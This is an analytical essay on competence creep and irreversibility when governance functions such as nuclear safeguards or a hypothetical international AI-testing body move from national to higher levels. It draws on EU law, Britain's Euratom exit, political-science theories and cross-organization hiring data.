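# Competence creep and irreversibility when AI governance moves to higher levels

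## What it means for a governance function to move up and not come back

AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions through which public authorities control how people build and use artificial intelligence. National governments do much of this work, the European Union (EU) does some, and a number of governments now want an international body to take on part of it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (the EU's executive) called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and for a possible international oversight body. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the call also included shared reporting of incidents and a possible role for the United Nations (UN).

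Critics of such transfers fear competence creep, in which the higher body takes on more than its members gave it. They also fear irreversibility, in which the members never get the function back, even if they come to want it.

Britain's departure from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shows where the second fear comes from. Nuclear safeguards are the reports and inspections by which a state demonstrates that nobody is diverting its civil nuclear material into weapons. While Britain belonged to Euratom, Euratom's staff did most of this work. When Britain decided to leave, its own Office for Nuclear Regulation had to take over. In October 2017 Mina Golshan, speaking for the regulator, told a committee of MPs that Euratom membership had made it unnecessary to build capacity in the field. The regulator had hired four people. It needed 10 to 12 more inspectors to meet Britain's international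 obligations and 20 to 25 to run something equivalent to Euratom, and it was recruiting from a small pool. Golshan said it was unrealistic to match Euratom's standards on day one (*Committee Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2017).

Britain had joined by treaty, not through trickery, and for over forty years it had no reason to pay for a skill that somebody else supplied.

### How a function moves up

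Competence, a term from EU law, is a level of government's legal power to act in a given field. The usual term for international bodies is mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that member states have given the body. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) defines a mandate more narrowly, as a request or directive for action in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of one of the UN's intergovernmental organs. Under either definition, the mandate belongs to the member states.

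A function can move up by treaty, as when the 2009 Lisbon Treaty transferred the negotiation of foreign direct investment agreements from national governments to the EU (Meunier 2017).

A governance function can also move up through ordinary law, without a treaty change. In many fields the EU and its member states share competence, and the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lets national governments legislate in those fields only to the extent that the EU has not. Each new EU law in a shared field therefore removes part of that field from national control, at least until the EU repeals the law.

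Lawmakers can also delegate a task to a specialised agency, and the delegation may be modest. The European Environment Agency, for example, supplies information to the EU's institutions but cannot adopt binding rules.

Finally, a function can move up through informal practice. EU law rules out harmonizing national education systems. *Competence Creep Revisited* (Garben, 2017) describes how European countries nonetheless converged on the same sequence of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees through the Bologna Process, which rests on two intergovernmental declarations with no formal legal effect. Governments then wrote the common structure into national law. A return is hard to picture in this case because there was no formal transfer to undo.

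Two principles in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*) are supposed to limit this upward movement in the EU. Under conferral, the EU has only the powers its member states gave it in the treaties, and all others stay with them. Subsidiarity limits when the EU should use the powers it has, by requiring that a higher level act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. It does not apply where the EU's competence is exclusive. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that in other areas the EU must show both that national action falls short and that its own action would do better.

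Conferral usually comes with enumerated powers, a closed list of what a body may do, with everything else left to its members. The EU's treaties come close to this by sorting fields into exclusive, shared and supporting competences, though the European Parliament notes that the list of shared fields is not exhaustive. Implied powers can also extend any such list. No founding text spells them out, but they follow from a body's purposes or its stated powers. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised them on several occasions, according to *Implied powers*, an entry in EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database.

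### Creep, authorized expansion and drift

Competence creep happens when a higher level of governance does more without its members openly deciding to give it more power. For example, the treaties gave the EU a competence in civilian research, and ordinary legislation then extended it to security and defence research, which national governments had always kept to themselves (Citi, 2014, *Revisiting Creeping Competences in the EU*).

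Authorized expansion is growth that members openly decide, by treaty change, new law or recorded vote. The Lisbon Treaty's transfer of investment agreements to the EU qualifies, since every member state ratified the treaty. It is a slightly awkward example, though, because Garben reads Meunier's account as showing that the Commission acquired a formal competence through covert entrepreneurship. An expansion can thus be formally authorized even if few of those who approved it paid much attention.

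Authorized expansion and creep are harder to tell apart when the change comes through legislation. The research laws Citi describes also went through a legislature, yet they count as creep. The sensible test is what the members were deciding. If they vote on whether the EU should have a power over defence research, that is authorized expansion. If they vote on a research programme under the civilian power, and defence research is included in it, that is creep, though fairly visible.

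Garben thinks this visible kind is the least worrying. On the narrowest definition, creep means only EU legislation in fields where the EU has no specific power to legislate. Garben's broader definition has six forms:

- legislation under a power meant for something else, such as the single market;
- court judgments that strike down national rules;
- international agreements, especially on trade;
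- "soft law", meaning targets and recommendations that do not formally bind;
- economic governance, such as conditions on rescue loans;
- parallel treaties or cooperation among the member states outside the EU's framework.

Legislation at least passes through the Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament. Soft law and parallel cooperation run mostly through government executives, with little involvement from parliaments, and national ministers often prefer this. Garben warns that limiting one form of competence growth may push growth into another. If so, a tight list of legislative powers for an AI body limits only one of several ways its powers can grow.

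Mission drift is a change in the purpose a body serves, whether or not its powers grow. Britain's nuclear regulator is a small example at the national level. *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the government plans to legislate to give the regulator an explicit secondary mandate. Such drift can happen openly, and it gives inspectors another purpose to weigh against the original one even if they gain no new powers.

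Drift can add topics to a body's work without making the body stronger. UN organs have issued more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946, and the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative*, a reform programme, lists a growing gap between mandates and resources among the organization's problems. Secretary-General António Guterres has complained that capacities are spread too thin. The UN takes on more topics every year, but its staff might be getting less done on each one.

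### Three questions about coming back

Irreversibility is how hard it is, legally, politically and practically, to return a function to a lower level. People who argue about it often have different obstacles in mind, so it helps to consider the three kinds of difficulty separately.

There is often a legal way to return a function to a lower level. Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, for instance, allows amendments to reduce the EU's competences as well as increase them. Drafters can also build in a way back from the start. A sunset clause ends a power or body on a set date unless somebody renews it, while a review clause only requires an evaluation by a set date. Over 85 percent of UN mandates contain no provision for review or termination, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025).

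Article 48 requires the common accord of the governments and ratification by every member state, so one satisfied member can keep a function where it is. An easier procedure doesn't guarantee change either. UN member states alone decide whether to create, review or retire mandates, and they have been trying to streamline them since 1954. At the 2005 World Summit they asked for a review of all mandates older than five years. That review took up mandates one at a time, in what the UN's 2025 report calls an "ultimately unmanageable process". It did not produce the results they wanted, and the problems it identified have since grown worse. The obstacle was the work of agreeing on thousands of small items, each of which presumably had a defender.

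Golshan's problem was whether the lower level could still do the job once its staff, data and expertise were gone. In Britain it could, at a cost. Susanna Smith, in *The Nuclear Safeguards Bill may not protect the UK's nuclear industry*, had warned that an inspector takes five years to train. The regulator's figure was 12 to 18 months, and events fit that better. A minister reported in the Department for Work and Pensions' letter *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2020) that the regulator had reached its target of 14 inspectors by March 2019 and had 22 safeguards specialists by October 2020. It also built a new reporting system and ran it alongside Euratom's for more than a year before taking over in January 2021. The regulator had put the cost of setting this up at £10 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

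The regulations that replaced Euratom safeguards in Britain had to be reviewed by January 2024. The energy ministry, DESNZ, judged them "broadly successful" in its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global inspectorate, was still able to reach its conclusions about Britain. On equivalence with Euratom, 33 percent of respondents called the new regime very successful and 55 percent moderately successful. These figures deserve little weight, because all the percentages in the review look like ninths, which suggests about nine respondents, and one of them was the regulator. The original impact assessment had estimated that costs would exceed benefits by £63 million over ten years. In 2026 ministers were still amending the rules, partly to remove leftovers from the Euratom system, as a debate on Westminster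 Brief, a site that carries parliamentary records, shows.

This is decent evidence that a lost capacity can be rebuilt in about three years, though the case was easy in some respects. Britain left Euratom altogether, so it needed nobody's agreement to take this one function back. Its regulator already employed 384 technical specialists, by Smith's count. It could also rely on the IAEA's minimum standard while it worked towards the higher one.

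A state that wanted to resume testing AI models might find it harder to get access to the models than to find staff. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* mentioned that in October 2026 the US government lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. Britain still had the institute during the block, but the institute could not get early access to those models.

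Lost capacity also makes the subsidiarity test circular. The principle favours the higher level when the lower one cannot do the job well enough. In 2017 it would have favoured Euratom over Britain for British safeguards, largely because Britain had relied on Euratom to do the work and lacked the capacity to do it alone.

### An international testing body

To apply these distinctions to AI, suppose that a group of states founds an international body to set a capability threshold, test AI models above it, and publish the results. The body cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and models below the threshold are outside its mandate.

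People are asking for something close to this. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a registry of security incidents, CNA reported. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) concluded that an adaptable, powerful institution with a manageable mandate would be beneficial, but that a badly designed one could be worse than leaving governance scattered.

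The testing body could grow in four ways.

- It could lower the threshold, so that it tests mid-sized models as well as the most capable ones.
- It could add new risks. A body that began with cyberattacks and biological weapons might move on to political persuasion, then to bias or the effects on jobs.
- It could gain the power to block releases. There is a precedent for this kind of step: Scholten and Scholten (2017) found that the EU had acquired powers of enforcement in areas where it previously could only regulate.
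- It could issue emergency orders, for example telling a company to take a model offline during a crisis, and keep the power after the crisis had passed.

Any of these could be authorized expansion, if the members vote for it on the record, but it could also happen through creep. The staff might reinterpret the threshold, or governments might start to treat a bad test result as a ban, which would give the body a blocking power that nobody granted it. Adding risks to test for on a fixed budget would dilute the testing, since the same testers would spend less time on each model.

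AI models improve quickly, so if the threshold stays where it is, more models cross it every year. The body's workload could multiply without any change to its mandate, and it would be odd to call that creep. But if the body raises the threshold to keep the work manageable, it stops testing models that its founders considered dangerous.

### What would count as evidence

Size alone is weak evidence of creep, because a larger budget or more staff may only mean more of the same work, or work that the members voted for. Better evidence is an activity that nobody can trace to the founding text or to a later open decision, especially if some members objected at the time or a court found that the body had overstepped. Evidence against creep would be bodies that still do roughly what their founders wrote down decades ago, or that grew only when members voted for it. Cases where courts or governments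 stopped a body from going further would also count against creep, or at least against the claim that nobody can hold a body to its listed powers.

A function may have stayed at the higher level for fifty years because nobody could get it back or because nobody wanted to, and only attempts to retrieve it can show which. If a good number of members tried to take a function back and failed, or took it back and then could not perform it, that is evidence of irreversibility. So is a sunset clause that members renew each time without examining whether they still need the power, though a renewal after a real argument proves much less. Evidence against irreversibility includes powers that lapsed on schedule and functions that members took back and performed successfully, as Britain did with its safeguards regime, though at some cost.

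Both kinds of evidence are biased toward bodies that expanded beyond their founding texts, because scholars write about these more often than about small technical offices that do one job for forty years. Counts that cover many organizations are less affected by this bias than individual case histories, though they are less precise about what each body did.

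## Theories of why mandates grow and are hard to return

Political scientists developed most of these theories by studying the European Community, which became the EU, because no other body above the state has taken on so much work. Some of the theories explain why a body gets more work and others explain why its members can't take that work back, and a theorist can easily be right about one and wrong about the other.

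### Why a body's work grows

In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas proposed the theory now called neofunctionalism. Its main mechanism is spillover, in which governments hand one sector to a common body, then find that the body can't run it properly unless they hand over neighbouring sectors too. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, use the example of coal and steel, which six European countries had pooled a few years before Haas wrote. A common market in bulky raw materials works badly if each country keeps its own transport policy, so governments come under pressure to pool transport policy too.

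Haas thought that unions and business associations would add to this pressure by lobbying the officials who now made the decisions and, if they liked the results, asking for more. The common body's staff would also add to it by brokering package deals in which each government gave up one thing and gained another.

Haas also forecast that a political community would emerge in Europe before the Treaty of Rome's transitional period ended at the close of 1969. This looked plausible for several years. Then the French president, Charles de Gaulle, effectively paralysed the Community in 1965 and 1966, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared the theory "obsolete". Interest in it revived when integration picked up again in the 1980s. Niemann and Schmitter think critics have made too much of the failed forecast, since by the early 1960s neofunctionalists had stopped predicting an end state. That is fair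 to Haas, but dropping the dated forecast also made the theory harder to refute.

The theory can still be tested by looking at the order in which a body acquires tasks. If spillover drives growth, new tasks should be close to the old ones and arrive after the old ones have run into trouble. Members of the hypothetical AI testing body, for example, might add incident reporting because test results are hard to interpret without knowing what went wrong after release. They would have no such reason to add the effects of AI on jobs, so if they added jobs first, something other than spillover would be the cause. It is also unclear how well the theory would apply to a global AI body. Niemann and Schmitter accept that it assumes members with diversified economies and democratic politics, and many members of a global body would lack one or the other.

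Another explanation focuses on the staff and draws on principal-agent theory, which economists devised for cases such as a client hiring a lawyer. The principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Pollack's *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (1999) treats the EU's member governments as principals and the Commission and the Court of Justice as their agents. Governments can restrict an agent in advance with narrow rules, monitor it, cut its budget, replace its leaders or overrule it with new legislation. But monitoring takes time and money, and imposing a sanction usually requires a vote.

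So staff should drift further when the vote needed to correct them is harder to win. Suppose the AI testing body's staff lower the threshold without asking its members. If a simple majority can overrule them, they have to stay fairly close to what the majority wants. If overruling them takes a unanimous vote, they can go as far as the most permissive member likes. In the EU, governments can sometimes overturn a Commission decision by majority, but overturning the Court's reading of the treaties takes a unanimous treaty change, so on this theory the judges should have moved further than the Commission.

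There is some evidence that the Court moved a long way. Andrew Moravcsik, a leading defender of the view that governments remain in control, conceded that its decisions clearly went beyond what most governments had foreseen or wanted. Pierson (1994) quotes this as a striking concession in *The Path to European Integration*.

None of this explains why staff would want growth. One answer is power and prestige. *The European Institutions as an Interest Group*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market British think tank, attributes the EU's growth to a vested interest shared by the Commission, Parliament, Court and Council, and to self-selection, since people who love the European project are likelier to work for it. But it attributes one of its main examples, the more than fifty EU labour regulations it counts since 1987, to a majority of member states imposing their own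 high standards on a more liberal minority. If so, governments were using the EU to get what they wanted, and the staff hadn't escaped anybody's control.

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore doubt that staff simply seek bigger budgets and more territory. They note that many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations. In their account, staff have power because people defer to impersonal rules and to expertise, and this lets staff define the problem they work on. Experts stretched "development" to cover rural development, basic needs and the restructuring of whole economies, which gave officials at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund grounds to place advisers inside governments and reorganize entire rural regions without having to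 ask for a larger mandate.

Barnett and Finnemore make a similar argument about "security", which came to include human rights abuses. That example is weaker because the UN Security Council, which classed the abuses of apartheid South Africa as a security threat, is a committee of governments.

Barnett and Finnemore also describe growth through exceptions. Staff bend a rule for good reasons, then do it again, until newcomers no longer know it was an exception. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that this happened at the UN refugee agency, which before 1980 insisted that refugees return home only safely and voluntarily, then gradually relaxed that requirement. They present this as a likely case and say they know of no study of the process in international organizations.

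Their theory implies that the danger depends less on how ambitious the staff are than on how vague the mission is, how little feedback the staff get, and how much one profession dominates. A mandate to test for "dangerous capabilities" leaves much more room for redefinition than a numerical testing threshold, and the people interpreting that mandate would mostly be AI safety researchers with similar training.

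According to *Inside Bureaucracy* (Zomerhuis, 2015), a master's thesis, their later book went further and claimed that international organizations tend to use their autonomy to expand. The thesis is based on a five-month internship at the Brussels office of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The office spent most of its time on advocacy and fundraising, which were not in the agency's mandate. The agency had given itself these tasks, which is understandable because it lives largely on donations. One office is thin evidence, but it suggests looking at how a body is funded as well as what its staff believe. Researchers have since tested such ideas by studying the IMF and job postings.

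### Why a function stays put

Pierson's explanation begins with politicians' short time horizons. Voters judge governments on recent results, so leaders care more about how a transfer of power affects them before the next election than about how it affects national autonomy in twenty years. Pierson cites a remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who refused to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Leaders may also be too busy to watch closely. They scrutinize the big treaties, but much policy takes shape between treaties, in committees of experts.

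By the time a later government objects, people have trained for the arrangement, invested in it and signed contracts that assume it will continue. Pierson borrows from economists who studied why inferior technologies survive and pointed to high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, the benefits of doing what everybody else does, and the expectation that a standard will last. All of these could apply to AI testing. A company that had built its release process around one international test would probably fight hard against a return to twenty national ones.

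If Pierson is right, a function should become harder to return as it gets older and more people build on it, whether or not the body that holds it is doing a good job. This is testable in principle, but in practice lock-in is hard to tell from contentment. As Pierson admits, lock-in often produces no conflict, because nobody campaigns for an option that has come to look impossible.

Pierson called leaving the Community "virtually unthinkable" for its members. Britain left in 2020, so the strong version of the claim was wrong, but its long struggle to leave fits the claim that exit gets harder. Pierson also does not think that unplanned change always moves power upward. Canada's founders wanted a highly centralized federation but left the provinces some activities that seemed trivial then. Those activities became very important once governments took up social policy, and Canada ended up less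 centralized than the United States. With AI, the same process could move power upward. If testing turns out to matter far more than the founders expected, a higher-level body responsible for it will become powerful without any change in its mandate.

Governments sometimes deliberately make a body hard to control. Pierson draws on Terry Moe, a scholar of American bureaucracy, who argued that politicians fear their opponents will one day run the agencies they create. The only way to shut the opponents out may be to shut themselves out too. Pollack mentions a related reason for independence, which is that a government may go easy on its own country's firms. An AI testing body would face this problem with the countries that host the leading labs. If a host government could take back the testing function whenever a result embarrassed one of its companies, the tests would be worth much less, even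 if it never did so.

Scharpf (1988) argues in *The Joint-Decision Trap* that common policies are hard to reverse because they stay in force when governments fail to agree on a change. Before a common policy exists, a government can use its veto to keep its own policy. Under unanimity, an existing common policy survives for as long as one member prefers it to the alternatives on offer, even if circumstances have changed and it no longer serves its original purpose.

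Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy. By the 1980s almost everybody considered it a failure. Europeans paid for it through both food prices far above world levels and taxes spent on buying, storing and disposing of the surplus. Even so, it took the combined threats of British exit and the policy's bankruptcy to get some ad hoc adjustments in 1984.

Critics of centralization tend to forget that the trap also makes it hard for the common body to gain authority, because governments that benefit from a veto won't give it up. Scharpf predicts a body that can neither gain authority easily nor return it, and whose policies are outdated. He also warned that members may lose the right to act alone in a field even where the common body can't agree on anything. For AI, this might be worse than competence creep, because members could be bound by a threshold that made sense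 when they signed but that they can no longer agree to change, and be barred from setting their own.

### The arithmetic of repeal

Most EU laws no longer need unanimity in the Council. The Treaty on European Union requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission normally has to propose a law's repeal, the Council has to pass it by the same majority, and in most fields the European Parliament has to agree.

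Governments that want to keep the law can therefore block repeal in two ways. Any 13 states can do so, because only 14 remain to vote for repeal, and the 13 smallest have about a tenth of the EU's people. Four states can also block it if together they have more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy have roughly 47 percent, but the treaty requires at least four states, so they would need one more, which could be as small as Malta.

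Suppose 15 EU states with 66 percent of the population pass an AI law, and ten years later only five states with 40 percent still support it. The other 22 states can't repeal it because they have only 60 percent of the population, so the law stays in force even though it could not pass today. As long as each side has at least four states and more than 35 percent of the population, the EU keeps whatever it already has, whether that is a law or no law.

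The Commission's role makes repeal even harder. Governments can ask the Commission for a proposal but can't force it to make one. Pollack explains that the Council can adopt a Commission proposal by qualified majority but can amend it only unanimously. So a majority that wants to return a function to the states may have to choose between a small cut proposed by the Commission and no change.

The majority requirement also slows growth, since new laws must meet it too. Scharpf doubted that the majority voting introduced by the Single European Act of 1986 would make much difference, because governments would go on protecting each other's vetoes. The Institute of Economic Affairs counted some fifty labour regulations, which suggests that it did make a difference, though this fits fairly well with Scharpf's underlying mechanism, in which policy starts to move once unanimity is no longer required.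 A sunset clause would require a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, to find the majority. They would need 15 states and 65 percent of the population to renew the law when it expired, and the four states that could have blocked its repeal could not stop it from lapsing.

Removing a power from the EU treaties takes every member's consent, so even Malta, with about 0.1 percent of the EU's population, could prevent it. Pollack calls treaty revision the "nuclear option", effective but difficult to use. A state can leave the EU without the others' consent, but then it takes back every function at once.

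### Accounts in which governments stay in charge

Moravcsik's theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, offers a simpler explanation, that functions stay at the higher level because governments still want them there. On this view, governments bargain for what their domestic interests want, and they delegate because a common body helps them keep their promises to one another. They accept the EU's institutions only to the extent that these strengthen their control over domestic affairs. Mandates should therefore grow mainly at treaty negotiations, in roughly the form governments intended.

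Pollack's study of the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam gives this some support. Governments gave new powers to the Commission, the Court and the Parliament, and attached elaborate controls to those powers. Pollack had also found that practical reasons for delegating, such as checking whether states comply or filling gaps in an agreement, accounted very well for the powers of the Commission and the Court in earlier treaties. They didn't account for the Parliament's powers, which Pollack attributes to governments' concern for democratic legitimacy.

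Pierson objects that one can almost always think up, after the event, some set of preferences that makes an outcome look like what governments wanted. But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that governments lack control because they rarely step in. Pierson quotes the political scientist Lisa Martin, who pointed out that staff who expect punishment will behave, so governments may not need to step in.

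Majone (2002), in *The European Commission*, calls the idea that centralization in the EU is inevitable a myth. The EU entered more and more policy fields, but the Maastricht and Amsterdam treaties ruled out harmonization (replacing differing national rules with common ones) in most of the new fields. Majone concludes that this expansion weakened the Commission in several respects, which a count of policy fields would not show.

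Christopher Bickerton, Dermot Hodson and Uwe Puetter argue in their influential book *The New Intergovernmentalism* (2015) that, since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, EU governments have kept cooperating more closely while avoiding new powers for the Commission and the Court. In their view, governments prefer to coordinate among themselves or create separate bodies such as the European Central Bank. If they are right, a new AI function would be more likely to go to a purpose-built agency or a council of governments than to the Commission. That would reassure people who worry about the Commission in particular, but it leaves largely open whether the function would ever return to national governments, and several small bodies may be harder to reform than one large one.

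Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argue in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that the public stopped going along with whatever elites agreed. They date the change to around the time of Maastricht, when European questions entered elections and referendums and became questions about national identity. Haas's generation had assumed that the public would consent. On Hooghe and Marks's account, transfers of authority should stall where voters notice them and feel that their identity is at stake, while technical matters that interest only specialists go through as before.

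French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005. Governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which nearly all of them ratified without a referendum. Public opposition can therefore hold back integration, but governments can work around it, and Garben's informal routes give them more ways to do so. In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, Schmitter (2002) expects governments to prefer expanding common tasks to contracting them, even when public opposition threatens their hold on office, and to scatter the new work across several institutions. Voters seem likely to ignore technical tasks such as testing AI models for hacking ability, but not decisions to take a popular model offline.

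### The value of waiting

Moving a function to a higher level of government may be worthwhile even if it can never be returned, provided the benefits are large enough. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of land development that would permanently destroy a natural area. If a decision can't be undone and better information will arrive later, a developer who looks only at expected benefits will build too readily, because building also gives up the chance to use that information.

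In a hypothetical example with arbitrary units, moving a function to a higher level of governance brings a benefit of 10 now and, with equal odds, either a further benefit of 20 or a loss of 30 later. Keeping the function at the lower level brings 0.

- If members can undo the transfer, they take the function back when it goes badly, and the transfer is worth 10 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 20.
- If they can't, they have to live with the loss, and it is worth 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5.
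- If they wait until they know how it would turn out, they give up the first 10 and centralize only if the news is good, so waiting is worth ½ × 20 = 10.

The irreversible transfer has a positive expected value, but waiting is still better. Real transfers lie between the first two cases. If members have a probability p of getting the function back when things go badly, centralizing now is worth 5 + 15p, which is better than waiting once p is above one third. If they can always get it back, but doing so reduces their payoff, centralizing now is better as long as the reduction is below 20. Britain's experience with nuclear safeguards, where a return was slow and costly but feasible, is therefore relevant to how much weight irreversibility deserves.

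Suppose waiting also risks lasting harm, for example from an untested model, and the expected harm is 8. Waiting is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, so centralizing is the better choice even though nobody can undo it. The two options are equal when the expected harm is 5. People who fear permanent damage from AI and people who fear a permanent AI authority both want to avoid irreversible losses, but they disagree about how large the expected losses are.

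The example assumes that the members learn something by waiting. If they can find out how a common body performs only by running one, they will know no more later than they do now. Centralizing later would then have an expected value of −5, so they would never do it. That makes waiting worth 0, and the irreversible transfer, worth 5, is better. The members might learn something from national pilots, or from a temporary body if it really is temporary.

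It also assumes that members who wait can still agree later, which Scharpf's account gives reason to doubt. If there is only an even chance of that, waiting is worth 5, the same as the irreversible transfer.

The least realistic assumption is that a single decision-maker bears all the gains and losses. Members can lose 30 in total while one or two of them gain, and under unanimity those one or two can block the function's return.

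## Counts across many international organizations

The EU's history alone can't show whether these theories hold, but political scientists have built datasets covering hundreds of international organizations. Some of these datasets record what an organization's staff work on, and others record whether the organization still exists.

### What the staff work on

The largest dataset on growth comes from *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, for which Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organizations posted between 2007 and 2024. Job postings describe the daily work of staff rather than the tasks governments set out in a charter. Governments usually approve the budget and the number of posts but leave the job descriptions to managers. Personnel officers told Liu that postings have to be accurate because misleading ones attract the wrong people.

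Liu labelled 3,106 postings by hand, using 27 categories such as health, trade and AI, and then trained a language model to label the rest. A posting that covers agriculture, development and trade counts as a third of a job in each. An organization's score on a topic is the average share of its new jobs that the topic takes up.

On this measure, organizations do a lot of work outside the fields their names suggest. Energy makes up only about 60 percent of the work the IAEA advertises, and the rest includes health, the environment and agriculture. Not all of this is creep, since the IAEA's statute already gives it a role in health. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has advertised less and less education work, although its formal responsibility for education has not changed.

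Liu also interviewed 14 staff members with experience at 11 organizations. They described senior managers who watch what their organization's most powerful member cares about and move staff towards it, because that member's attention brings money and relevance. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), a department head reportedly favoured climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". At the Caribbean Development Bank, many members and the staff wanted projects for the private sector, but Canada was not interested and the idea struggled to get onto the agenda. Canada cared about gender, and the bank took on more gender work.

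Managers sometimes go further than the powerful member wants. Two interviewees said the United States had repeatedly warned the ILO off climate issues unrelated to labour. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior US Treasury official in an administration that supported climate cooperation, said the IMF should not be a climate expert. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the IMF's core work. When an activity grows without a change of mandate and over the largest member's objections, it is about as clear a case of creep as this kind of evidence can provide.

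### The tests on AI and climate

Liu used a difference-in-differences design to test whether the leading state matters. This design compares the change in one group after an event with the change over the same period in a group that the event should not have affected. The event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the comparison group was 24 organizations whose work has little to do with AI, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources.

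Liu then divided the other organizations by whether their leading state, defined as the member with the largest economy, talked more about AI in its speeches to the UN General Assembly after the release. In the 48 organizations where it did, the share of new work on AI and telecommunications rose by 23.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. In about seventy organizations where it did not, there was no significant change.

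This is the most direct evidence there is on how international organizations responded to AI, but the number is shakier than it looks.

- It covers telecommunications and AI together, because few postings concerned AI as such. Across all organizations, AI made up only about a tenth of one percent of new work even at the end of the period. The language model also missed about a quarter of the AI postings in Liu's test set.
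- Nearly all of the 48 organizations are European, and most are EU agencies, whose largest member economy is Germany. EU institutions were negotiating a law on AI at the time, so some of this growth may have been authorized. Liu got the same result after leaving out the European Commission, but the other agencies belong to the same political system.
- Liu treated the United States, China and Indonesia as exceptions. All three mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu judged that they did not want general multilateral governance of it. That is a fair description of US policy in those years. It also moved the IMF, the World Bank and much of the UN system into the group that the theory expects to stay put, and they did stay put. Under the speech rule alone, they would have counted against the theory.
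- When Liu dropped the comparison group and looked only at the trend before and after the release, the estimated jump ranged from 11 to 28 points depending on the period, and the lowest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Liu finished collecting postings in March 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. So the safest reading is that European bodies moved quickly towards digital work, though probably by less than the headline figure, and that US-led bodies had not done so by then.

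The climate results follow the same pattern. Liu estimates that after the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, organizations whose leading state had become keener on climate each hired on average the equivalent of 121 extra people to work on it, though the comparison group had only four organizations. In the year after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, the climate share of new work fell by about 26 percentage points in US-led development organizations, relative to organizations with other leading states. Across all US-led organizations, the fall was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

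Liu describes Japan as the country that shaped the Asian Development Bank's climate work, but the statistical tests classify the bank as US-led because the American economy is larger. If the real leader is sometimes a different country from the one assigned, the tests are only a rough check on the theory.

Liu also tested whether government funding was driving the new work. Donors often earmark contributions, meaning they restrict them to a topic. In 90 organizations, more earmarked climate money in one year did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later. This supports the view that staff acted before governments did.

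The development banks hired fewer climate specialists after 2016. This matters for irreversibility because Pierson's account implies that people who had built careers on climate work would defend it. Apparently they couldn't, or didn't, at least in these banks. Staff can drop a topic they took up to please a powerful member once that member loses interest. This is only limited comfort to critics of centralization, since no government regained a power when the hiring fell.

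These results suggest that the hypothetical AI testing body's largest member would influence which extra risks the staff look at more than the wording of its mandate would. If that member worried about political persuasion, the body would probably start hiring persuasion experts, and it might stop after an election there.

### What the IMF's economists write about

*Global Governance Unbound?* (2024), by Carnegie, Clark and Chung, covers one organization, the IMF, in much more detail. It examines 3,571 papers that IMF staff published from 2004 to 2018, using an algorithm that groups pages with similar content into topics without a preset list of topics.

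The number of topics per year fluctuated until 2015 and rose steadily from 2016. Over the whole period the algorithm found 502 topics, of which four concerned climate and five concerned gender. Both subjects were rare before 2015 and grew after it, but no single climate topic reached 1 percent of the pages in any year, and no single gender topic reached 3 percent.

Before 2015 the word "climate" mostly appeared near words like "business" and "investment", because the economists were writing about the business climate. After 2015 it appeared near "mitigation" and "adaptation".

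There is less evidence about what the new topics displaced. The amount of text per year stayed roughly constant while the number of topics grew, so coverage of some topics presumably shrank, but the study does not measure which core subjects received less. Its claims about displacement are stronger in its introduction than in its results. One of Liu's IMF interviewees did say that new climate economists were blocking the hiring of traditional macroeconomists. Liu also put average staff growth in UN organizations at about 3 percent a year, which leaves little room to add a subject without cutting another.

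The study also looked at IMF lending to 106 countries between 2000 and 2019, because staff papers are not decisions. After 2015, countries where gender inequality worsened became less likely to get a loan, whereas before 2015 they had been more likely to get one. Countries with growing damage from climate disasters became more likely to get one, though this result passes only a loose test of statistical significance. The disaster result may not reflect an expansion of the IMF's role, since a hurricane can leave a country unable to pay for its imports, and the IMF exists to lend to countries in that position.

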